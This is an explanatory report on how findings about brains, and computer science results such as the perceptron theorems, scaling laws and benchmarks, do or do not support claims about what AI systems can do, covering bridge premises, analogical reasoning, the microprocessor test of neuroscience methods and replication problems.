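# Brains as evidence about machines: how neuroscience and computer science claims about AI capability are supported

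## How a fact about brains becomes a claim about machines

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or proving a theorem. The two fields have traded ideas since the 1940s, and people have long used facts about brains to predict what machines will be able to do. Some argue that human-level AI is possible because brains exist. Others argue that a particular kind of program will never reach human level because it lacks something every brain has. Using brains as evidence is reasonable enough, since for most of that time the human brain was the only example of human-level intelligence available to study.

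A fact about brains supports a claim about machines only with a further premise. For example, someone might argue that because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, human-level AI can too. Getting from the neuroscience finding to the prediction about AI requires a premise that usually goes unstated, roughly that a machine of human design can match whatever a brain does while using about as much power. A premise that connects a finding about one thing to a conclusion about another is a bridge premise.

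The 20-watt figure has been used to support different conclusions. A 2023 Fortune article cites it alongside an estimate that ChatGPT used as much electricity that January as 175,000 people, to argue that AI should be modelled on a circuit in the brain. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, cites the same figure in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* and concludes that no artificial network could ever run on so little power. The conclusions differ because the bridge premises differ. The energy comparison is also weaker than it looks. ChatGPT answers many people at once, so its total electricity use is a poor guide to the power behind one conversation. Leo Kozachkov, a researcher at IBM, points out in the Quanta article that nobody has settled whether a brain's training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution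 or only one lifetime.

A claim's evidential standing is the strength of its support, which depends on what kind of evidence is behind it, how often researchers have replicated that evidence, and what could overturn it. The finding and the bridge premise each have their own standing, so even a very solid measurement cannot make up for a poorly supported bridge premise.

### Neurons, real and artificial

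The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, with some 100 trillion connections between them. A neuron receives signals mostly on thin branches called dendrites. If the input is strong enough, or arrives in the right pattern, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses the pulse releases chemicals that either excite the receiving neuron or inhibit it. Brains learn in large part by changing the strength of their synapses. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, with areas for sight, hearing, movement and other functions.

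An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this. It consists of simple units, and each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

During training, the computer sets the weights by running the network on an example, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Backpropagation, the method for calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, did not come directly from neuroscience. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a large artificial neural network that developers first train to predict text and today usually train further by other methods. All these networks run as arithmetic on ordinary chips, with no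 physical wires between their units.

The ancestor of the artificial unit appeared in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which tried to describe nervous activity in the notation of logic. McCulloch and Pitts kept the all-or-none pulse, the threshold a neuron must reach before it fires, the division of synapses into exciting and inhibiting ones, the short delay at each synapse, and the closed loops through which activity can circulate. A neuron in their model fires if enough exciting synapses were active one time-step earlier and no inhibiting synapse was. Suppose the threshold is two. If neurons A and B each make one exciting synapse onto C, then C fires only when both have fired, so it computes the logical "and". If A and B each make two exciting synapses onto C, either is enough to make it fire, so it computes "or".

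McCulloch and Pitts left many properties of real brains out of their model. They fixed each neuron's threshold, although real neurons become more or less excitable after firing, and they fixed the wiring, although real brains learn. They also made every neuron run on a common clock and ignored malfunctions. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, goes through these assumptions one at a time and finds that McCulloch and Pitts knew very well how much they had simplified. They gave a mathematical defence, that for any net that changes through learning, one can write down a fixed net that behaves equivalently. But they wrote that neither of them "conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

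Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 framework is "complete rubbish" because nervous systems are not wired that way. The framework does miss a great deal about brains. Cobb gives the example of a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that signals when the body stretches. It fires faster the further the maggot stretches, so its signal is a matter of degree rather than a yes or a no. But the framework was very good engineering. As Piccinini recounts, John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's technique to describe the design of digital computers, and their nets are what engineers now call logic gates. A poor account of neurons can therefore lead to a machine that works, and the machine's success is not evidence that the account was right.

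### Four forms of argument

This report sorts arguments from brains to machines into four forms, which differ in what they require from neuroscience. This is not an established classification, and real arguments often mix the forms.

| Form | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Brains do it, so some physical system can. | Brains hold conversations, so a physical system can hold a conversation. |
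| Sufficiency | Brains do it by a certain method, so a machine with that method will do it too. | Brains save energy by learning and storing memories in the same place, so a chip that does likewise will save energy. |
| Necessity | Brains need a certain feature to do it, so a machine without that feature cannot. | Brains need many kinds of neuron to reason, so a network of identical units cannot reason. |
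| Quantity | Brains use a certain amount of computation or data, so machines will need about that amount. | The brain has 100 trillion connections, so a human-level network will need about 100 trillion weights. |

An existence argument needs almost no neuroscience. Its main premise is that the brain is a physical thing, and Richards and Lillicrap (2022), in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, write that they know of no brain scientist who doubts this, although some philosophers do. The argument concludes only that some physical system can do what the brain does, and that system might be one that nobody can build, or one that takes a thousand years to design. A bolder version adds that evolution found the design without foresight, so the problem cannot be harder than blind search could solve. That limits the difficulty, but the limit is very high, given how long evolution had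 and how many animals it had to work with. The 20-watt argument is sound as an existence argument, since the brain is a physical system that does human-level work on 20 watts. It goes wrong when people extend it to silicon chips without noticing that they have added a premise.

Sufficiency arguments also require someone to know the brain's method well enough to copy it. Texas A&M University's *Artificial intelligence that uses less energy by mimicking the human brain* (2025) describes a design that joins learning and memory, as brains do, and learns on the fly. The bridge premise is that brains use little energy because they join the two (and not, say, because their signals are slow), and that doing the same in a chip would also save energy. Engineers can test such a premise directly by building the chip. Claims about size are harder to test. Researchers connected with Los Alamos National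 Laboratory regard brain-like computers with a little over 100 billion connections as proof that the approach can grow to the brain's complexity, which would take about a thousand times as many connections. Even if it does, the resulting machine may not be as capable as a brain.

Arguments from quantity compare the size of a network with the size of the brain, but nobody has established how many weights, each a single number, are equivalent to one synapse, a living chemical structure. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern deep network needs between five and eight layers of units to reach the complexity of a single biological neuron. By that measure, a network with one weight for each connection in the brain would fall far short of the brain. But if much of a neuron's complexity only keeps the cell alive, or does a job that software can do more simply, the same measure would overestimate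 the size of network needed. Forecasts that use the brain's computing power to estimate when human-level AI will arrive share this uncertainty.

Necessity arguments need the most neuroscience. The arguer must first show that brains have the feature, which is often the easy part. The second step is to show that the feature produces the ability, and is not there for some other reason such as growth, repair or the limits of living cells. The third is to show that nothing else could do the same job, which no study of brains can establish alone. Cronin (2014), in *It works like the brain. So?*, explains why even the second step is hard. He says neuroscientists know many true things about the brain but not which of them matter for how it computes, and serious guesses about the basic unit range from quantum effects to regions of tissue millimetres across. McCulloch and Pitts had already met a formal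 version of the problem. They designed a net to explain why a very brief touch of something cold can feel hot, then remarked that other nets, given other assumptions about the receptors, would produce the same illusion. If several mechanisms can produce one behaviour, finding one of them in a brain does not rule out the rest.

Ramaswamy comes close to a necessity argument when he tells Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain does, and that adding biological detail would play a huge role in changing this. But a network might reach the same answers without reasoning like a brain, so a forecaster who relied on his claim could be wrong about what networks can do even if the claim is true. Necessity arguments are also the easiest to refute, because one machine that lacks the feature and still does the task is enough, provided the test of the task is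 fair.

### What makes an analogy strong

The standard philosophical tools for judging such comparisons come from Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote about analogy in the 1960s and built on terms John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets them out. An analogical argument uses what people know about a source to draw a conclusion about a target. The positive analogy is the known similarities between the two, and the negative analogy is the known differences. Predictions come from the neutral analogy, which is whatever people know about the source but have not yet established for the target.

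An inventor in 1890 could have reasoned from birds to flying machines. Both are heavier than air and need air moving over a wing to hold them up (positive). The machine would have no muscles or feathers (negative). Whether its wings must flap is an open question (neutral), and the inventor needs a way to answer it.

An argument from analogy needs relevant similarities, not just many of them. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but the shared rules give no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being carried over, and that the target not lack any essential part of the source. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid,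 for example, and in Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Critics find Mary Hesse's rules for analogical arguments too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. This was a good argument, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal. Which differences count as essential also depends on what one is trying to infer. Paul Bartha's later version handles this better because it starts from the particular conclusion. One explains how the shared features bring about the further feature in the source, then checks whether anything in the target breaks that connection.

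Under Bartha's test, the inventor should ask what flapping does for a bird. It drives the bird forward and helps to keep air moving over the wings. An engine with a propeller can do both, so the necessity argument from flapping fails, and every airliner is a counterexample. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so the existence argument for heavier-than-air flight succeeds. A quantity argument from the bird's wing area per kilogram would mislead, because lift grows with the square of speed and an aeroplane can fly much faster than a bird.

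People often cite aeroplanes to show that AI need not imitate brains. Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, uses them to argue that brains are not exempt from the laws of computation, just as the same forces of lift and drag act on birds and aeroplanes even though they may not fly alike. We can confidently say that flight requires lift but not feathers because we have a theory of flight that covers both birds and aeroplanes. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence for brains and computers, so we can't yet tell whether many features of brains are necessary for intelligence. The aeroplane example shows that it can be wrong to argue that a machine needs a feature because its natural counterpart has it, but it doesn't show that any particular argument of this kind about brains is wrong.

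### Is the brain a computer?

If the brain were a computer, facts about brains might seem to apply to machines without further argument. People have long disputed whether it is one, and history gives the sceptics some support. The psychologist Marcus concedes that Descartes compared the brain to a hydraulic pump and Freud compared it to a steam engine, and that neither comparison lasted. He thinks the computer is a better candidate, and that the usual objections apply only to computers that execute a stored program one step at a time. Modern computers increasingly do many things in parallel, as brains do. Brains may be analog, working with smooth quantities instead of separate digits, but most early computers were analog too.

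Richards and Lillicrap argue that the two camps disagree mostly because they use "computer" in different senses. In computer science, a computer is any physical machinery that could in theory carry out every computable function, meaning every function that a finite mechanical recipe can calculate. A thrown ball does not qualify, because it traces one computable curve and can do nothing else. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program, given enough time, so the brain is literally a computer by this definition. Outside computer science, people usually mean a manufactured device that handles separate symbols in sequence and turns inputs into outputs. Brains are not much like that, and Richards and Lillicrap think critics such as Paul Cisek and Romain Brette are right to say so. Cisek, for instance, objects that brains constantly control a body in a changing world and do not just process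 inputs. Computer scientists would reply that computers can control things too.

This seems right about the word, but it gives a forecaster less than one might hope, because it depends on the pencil and paper. Piccinini shows that McCulloch and Pitts did not prove, as many people believe, that nets of neurons can compute anything a digital computer can. They stated, without proof, that their nets would match a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer) if given a tape to read and write on, and would compute less without one. Stephen Kleene later proved that the nets without a tape are equivalent to finite automata, a weaker class of machine.

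Another problem with the definition is that it implies a brain with enough paper can do whatever a computer can do, while a forecast about AI depends on the reverse, that a computer can do whatever a brain can do. Some writers have claimed that brains can solve problems no algorithm can solve, which would make the reverse false. Richards and Lillicrap answer that nobody has ever convincingly demonstrated this. The reverse claim is therefore fairly plausible, though mainly because there is no known counterexample. It also holds only "in theory", ignoring limits of time, memory and energy, so it doesn't support a forecast that a machine will do the work on 20 watts.

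## What neuroscience methods can establish: the microprocessor test

Sufficiency and necessity arguments both depend on knowing which features of a brain produce an ability. Neuroscientists have standard methods for identifying them, but it is hard to check how well they work because nobody has an independent account of the brain to compare the results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a computer chip, which engineers designed and understand completely. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio.

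Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, of an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the packaging off several of these chips with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games, and Jonas and Kording could read or change any transistor in it. They treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulation ran too slowly and had no joystick. The chip only started each game and produced ten seconds of images.

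Engineers can say exactly what the chip is doing during those ten seconds. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns it into signals that switch other circuits on and off. An arithmetic circuit might then add two numbers and put the result in a register, a small store on the chip. A clock synchronizes these steps. The arithmetic circuit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, so Jonas and Kording could judge how much of it each method recovered.

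### What each method seemed to show

In a lesion study, researchers look at what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing the transistor to stay on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. Damage to 1,565 of the transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

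Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit such as an adder, and a game fails if its start-up happens to depend on that circuit. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though someone who got this result from a brain might conclude that some of the 186 were. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games. Forcing a transistor on is also not quite the same as removing it, since a transistor stuck on can disrupt circuits that might have worked without it.

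A tuning curve plots a neuron's firing rate against some property of what the animal sees or does. To make one for a transistor, Jonas and Kording counted each change from off to on as a spike, then plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, and in a visual area of a brain they would have looked like brightness detectors. Yet none of the five published examples has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, which change both the picture and the chip's other work.

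Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. Jonas and Kording found that almost any two of the 64 transistors they examined switched nearly independently, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions, so the pattern is weak evidence about what kind of system produced it.

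Electrodes can also record the summed activity of a patch of brain, called the local field potential. The equivalent on the chip is the average amount of switching in a region, and these averages looked quite like brain signals. Different regions had different rhythms, and the strength of the signal fell with frequency roughly as a power law (in proportion to 1/fᵃ, where f is the frequency and a is a constant). Some researchers take this pattern as a sign that a brain keeps itself near the boundary between order and disorder. The chip does not regulate itself this way, and its rhythms are by-products of the computation.

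Jonas and Kording then used the regional signals to estimate which parts of the chip influence which. They used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of signal X improves a prediction of signal Y beyond what Y's own past provides. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic). But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although decoding is independent, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

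An algorithm sorted the transistors in the wiring diagram into types by their pattern of connections. One type held stored values in time with the clock, two others mostly served as inverters (which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa), and another controlled three of the registers. Jonas and Kording first published this analysis in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), and presented it as a success because the types matched structure that computer architects would recognise. In 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive". The chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and knowing the groups falls far short of explaining how the processor runs a program. The later judgement seems fair to me, even though the algorithm found real structure, because it took the original schematics to say what the structure was for.

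The last method, dimensionality reduction, summarises the activity of many units with a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but a researcher without the list of 25 would have had no way to label the six signals, and even with labels they do not explain how the chip processes information.

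The methods produced a mixture of true, false and trivial results, and Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they had the chip's design. They did not score the methods. Whether the results amount to "understanding" is their own judgement, although that judgement is hard to disagree with after reading the list.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording argue that if these methods mislead on a simple system that people understand, nobody should trust them on a complicated one that people don't. More data would not help, since they already had all the data from the chip. The argument also needs a bridge premise, this time from a machine to the brain, that whatever made the methods fail on the chip is also true of brains. Jonas and Kording admit that brains are slower and far more parallel than the chip, and that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs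 than a transistor. But they think many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has far fewer modules and does exactly the same thing every time.

Scientific American's *Is Neuroscience Limited by Tools or Ideas?* replies that the methods' failure on the chip matters little, because the chip keeps its processor separate from its memory and nobody expects a brain to have that architecture. It adds that the same methods have worked well when neuroscientists treated the brain as a processor of signals and images, especially in the primate visual system, and that the machine vision industry has benefited from the results.

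This reply works better against some of the chip results than others. The chip can run any program, and Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ only in their software, so a search for transistors devoted to one game could never have succeeded. Many brain areas do have lasting specialities, so lesions there are more informative. The tuning result is harder to dismiss, because a hidden common cause can mislead researchers in any system. The transistors looked like brightness detectors because the stage of the game affected both their activity and the screen's brightness. As for machine vision, an idea from neuroscience can be useful to engineers even if it describes the brain incorrectly, as McCulloch and Pitts's model of neurons did.

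Another reply is that careful researchers combine methods. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on larval zebrafish, which try to hold their position in a stream. The researchers moved stripes beneath each fish to imitate flowing water and recorded nearly all the neurons in its brain. They picked out small groups of neurons whose activity followed the stripes or the tail movements, and destroyed some of these groups with a laser. Some effects were expected, such as weaker swimming. But destroying one area that researchers thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often. In other experiments, they stimulated small groups of neurons directly and mapped which other neurons responded.

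Benster thinks this kind of work could succeed even on a chip. A researcher could vary the voltage on one transistor to learn what it does, then work up through gates to adders and whole modules. This is harder to do for a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of modules at all. The zebrafish experiment also supports Jonas and Kording in one respect, because without the laser the researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the swimming area from its activity.

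Even when researchers combine methods, they need to know what to look for. Jonas and Kording write that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the chip study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues want that theory to come from studying behaviour first. They follow the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr compared studying neurons alone to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

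### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence neuroscientists collect differ in how much they can prove about a mechanism. The table ranks each kind on its own, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Activity in this part goes along with a stimulus or an action. | Whether the activity contributes anything |
| Wiring diagram | These parts can influence each other directly. | What the connections do, and when |
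| Natural lesion | People who lose this tissue tend to lose this ability. | Which part of the damaged tissue mattered, and how the rest of the brain adapted |
| Controlled perturbation | Changing this part changes the behaviour. | How the part does its work, and whether another part could replace it |

The wiring diagram's place is the most debatable. Krakauer and colleagues point out that neuroscientists know every cell and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans* and still can't fully explain its behaviour. On the chip, though, the wiring diagram made the whole simulation possible, because engineers also knew what each transistor does with its inputs. Nobody knows this about every neuron in a brain. That knowledge would make a brain's wiring diagram far more useful, but the chip shows that a researcher could then have a working copy of a brain and still not understand it.

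Controlled perturbation ranks highest because the experimenter decides what changes, which rules out many hidden common causes. It can still mislead if the experimenter changes only one thing at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, demonstrated this on a very small network evolved to play Space Invaders. The network played poorly, scoring 337 on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Silencing the unit labelled neuron 0, along with all 11 of its connections, did almost no harm. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. An experimenter who silenced only whole units would therefore have wrongly concluded that neuron 0 contained nothing important.

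To sort this out, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned many units together and calculated each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. One puts the units in a random order, adds them one by one, and records how much the score changes when a given unit joins:

change due to unit i = score(earlier units and i) − score(earlier units alone)

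The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. There are too many orders to try them all, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000. Unlike the single lesions, this measure showed that neuron 0 was the most influential unit in the network and that nearly all of its influence came from its connection to itself.

Brains show similar effects. In the Sprague effect, one lesion takes away an ability and a second lesion elsewhere partly or wholly restores it, so the tissue destroyed by the first lesion cannot have been strictly necessary. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the Shapley calculation to patients, dividing the brain into 150 areas and a remainder. But strokes do not produce every combination of damaged areas, and no ethical experiment could produce the missing ones.

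None of the four kinds of evidence is enough to show that AI needs something brains have, because even an ideal perturbation experiment shows only that a particular brain uses a particular part.

### How reliable the findings are

Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free data. Neuroscientists usually have noisy data from a limited number of animals or people, so they have to ask whether a finding would replicate before asking what it means.

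Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. *Power Failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) estimated it for 730 neuroscience studies covered by 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The paper treated each pooled result as the true size of the effect and calculated how likely each study was to detect it. The median power was 21%, while researchers usually aim for 80%.

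Low power also makes positive findings less believable. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of the others. With 21% power, they will confirm about four of the true ideas and get four false alarms, so about half their discoveries will be wrong. With 80% power, they would confirm 16 and still get four false alarms. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because an effect has to look large to stand out from the noise.

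Results also depend on who analyses the data. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same functional MRI (fMRI) scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each team answered yes or no to the same nine hypotheses, and no two teams processed the data in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams answered yes. The teams' intermediate maps of brain activity agreed much better than their answers did, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from choices made late in the analysis, such as where to set a threshold.

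In *Reproducible Brain-Wide Association Studies Require Thousands of Individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three large collections of scans, from about 50,000 people in total, to examine studies that link differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. The median correlation was tiny, at 0.01, and finding correlations that replicated took samples of thousands of people. The median study of this kind had about 25 participants, so few that chance alone can lead two studies to opposite conclusions about the same link. This result does not cast doubt on all brain imaging, since researchers can find out which area of a person's cortex responds to faces by scanning a few people many times.

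An argument about AI that starts from a single small scanning study therefore rests on a weak finding, whether or not its bridge premise holds. Findings that many laboratories have repeated with different methods, such as the existence of neural spikes and specialised visual areas, are better supported.

### What researchers can do with an artificial network

Researchers who have an artificial neural network's weights, which companies often keep private, have almost the same access to it that Jonas and Kording had to their chip. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) lists what they can know: every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule, and every training example. They can also rerun the network from exactly the same state with one thing changed, which is impossible with a brain because the first trial has already changed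 it.

Many neuroscience experiments have close counterparts in research on AI models, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares them. A neuroscientist might stimulate neurons with an electrode, or with light after altering them genetically. Someone working on a language model can delete a unit or use activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another. For example, a researcher could ask a model for the capital of France, then for the capital of Italy, and copy one layer's activity from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris" to the question about Italy, that layer carried information about which country the question concerned. The experiment takes seconds, and anyone with the model's weights can repeat it exactly.

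Access to training matters as well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday and came back to find that the network, which had long seemed only to memorise its examples, had suddenly begun to get new ones right. Other researchers have since repeated the effect, known as grokking, and measured how the network becomes simpler inside as it happens, whereas nobody could follow a child's learning in this way.

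This access makes networks a good place to test the methods of neuroscience. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, considers them better for this than a chip because their units add up weighted inputs much as neurons do, and because they learn their tasks instead of following a design. She proposes analysing a network with a standard method, forming a hypothesis about how it works, and then altering the network to test the hypothesis. The methods have already run into trouble on networks as well as chips. Several studies have found that units with sharp tuning matter less to a network's performance than neuroscientists' interest in such cells would suggest, and that strong tuning can even go with worse performance. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used known networks in place of the brain and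 found that common methods for comparing models with brain recordings did not reliably identify the right model.

Full access still does not guarantee understanding, as the microprocessor test showed. A neuroscientist with a puzzling result can suppose that the explanation lies in an unrecorded region. Lindsay points out that a researcher with an artificial network has no such excuse, and often still cannot give a satisfying explanation. The researcher can read every weight, but the weights came from training and no engineer chose them for a purpose, so there is no schematic to check an interpretation against. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field that studies the mechanisms inside such networks as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

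Some researchers doubt that a simple account of a large network exists, and think neuroscience should settle for describing the architecture, the learning rule and the goal of learning. Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect some description of networks and brains that is shorter than a list of every weight and activity, but she accepts that a satisfying one may not exist.

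## What computer science methods can establish: theorems, scaling laws and benchmarks

Computer scientists study machines directly, but their claims about AI usually still need a bridge premise. A theorem applies to an idealised machine, a scaling law to a model's prediction error, and a benchmark score to a fixed list of tasks. All of these can be very well supported without establishing what an AI system will be able to do.

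### Rosenblatt's guarantee

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that could learn to recognise patterns from examples. Its core is a unit much like McCulloch and Pitts's neuron, except that its weights and its threshold, θ, can change:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise

In a simple version of the learning rule, the perceptron changes nothing after a right answer. If it answers 0 when the right answer is 1, it adds 1 to the weight of each active input and lowers the threshold by 1. If it answers 1 when the right answer is 0, it does the reverse. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs is learning "or", which is 1 when at least one input is on. It starts with both weights and the threshold at 0 and cycles through the four cases in order (neither input on, only the second, only the first, both). It makes four mistakes,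 ends with both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0, and answers correctly from then on.

Rosenblatt proved that this kind of learning will find weights that sort the inputs correctly, if such weights exist and the machine sees enough examples. Sejnowski (2020), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, recounts that the US Office of Naval Research gave Rosenblatt the equivalent of $1 million today to build a large perceptron, with motors that adjusted the weights.

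The guarantee depends on that "if", and some very simple tasks fail the condition. "Exclusive or" (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. To compute it, a perceptron's weights would have to satisfy four requirements:

- neither input on, answer 0: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, answer 1: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, answer 1: w₂ > θ
- both on, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The top line requires θ to be zero or more, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. The last line requires the opposite. No weights satisfy all four lines, so training cannot find a solution.

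Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives a weight of 1 from each input and −2 from the hidden unit. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) focuses more on pictures than on XOR, the example most people remember. The perceptrons it studies process a black-and-white figure in two stages. Many small detectors each check a limited part of the figure and output 1 or 0, and a single unit then takes a weighted vote of these outputs. The theory requires a limit on the detectors, because a detector that covered the whole figure might do the entire task alone.

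Some tasks that look hard are easy for a perceptron. It can test whether a figure is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, using detectors that each check only three points. If two points are in the figure and a point on the straight line between them is not, the figure isn't convex. But no perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch can determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

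The proof uses four versions of a long figure that differ only at the ends. The original is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. The figure is too long for any detector to cover both ends. If the perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly, each change alone must raise the vote enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". Because no detector covers both ends, the increases add up when both changes are made. The perceptron therefore wrongly outputs "yes" for the fourth figure, which is in two pieces. The argument has the same structure as the XOR proof, with the ends of the figure in place of the inputs.

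Minsky and Papert extended the result to detectors that each look at only a few points, which can be anywhere in the picture. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that recognises connected figures needs detectors that each look at many hundreds of points. A perceptron that tells whether the number of black points is odd or even needs at least one detector that looks at the whole grid.

Minsky and Papert also criticised how people used Rosenblatt's guarantee. They thought it "vacuous" to cite the theorem as assurance that a perceptron will eventually learn, because a real perceptron has a finite number of possible settings and could find a correct one by trying them all. They wanted to know how much faster it learns than it would by blind search, and they showed that for some geometric tasks, learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid.

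These proofs are as certain as anything in science, but their implications for intelligence are open to dispute. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, pointed out in 1970 that people can't see whether a large number of dots is odd or even, and that they can't easily see connectedness either. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell by eye which is which. Block wanted a model of human perception, so he wasn't disappointed by a machine that failed where people fail. The theorem about connectedness counts against perceptrons as a route to human-level vision only if such vision requires seeing connectedness at a glance, and Block had good evidence that it doesn't.

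### What they only guessed

Rosenblatt and his colleagues knew the limits of a single layer of adjustable weights and regarded it as a first step. They wanted to study networks with more layers but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert gave these networks little space. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. In a 1971 report they again said they believed a machine with a hidden layer could do little more than a simple perceptron, but they admitted that almost nothing was known about such machines.

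This guess was wrong. According to Sejnowski, many people took the doubt as definitive, and researchers abandoned the field until the 1980s, when he and Geoffrey Hinton introduced a method that could train multilayer networks. Backpropagation, which appeared around the same time, was much more efficient. Sejnowski helped bring about the revival he describes, and he probably overstates the book's role in the decline. A large group at the Stanford Research Institute had given up neural networks in 1966, three years before the book came out, and Rosenblatt was also short of money by then.

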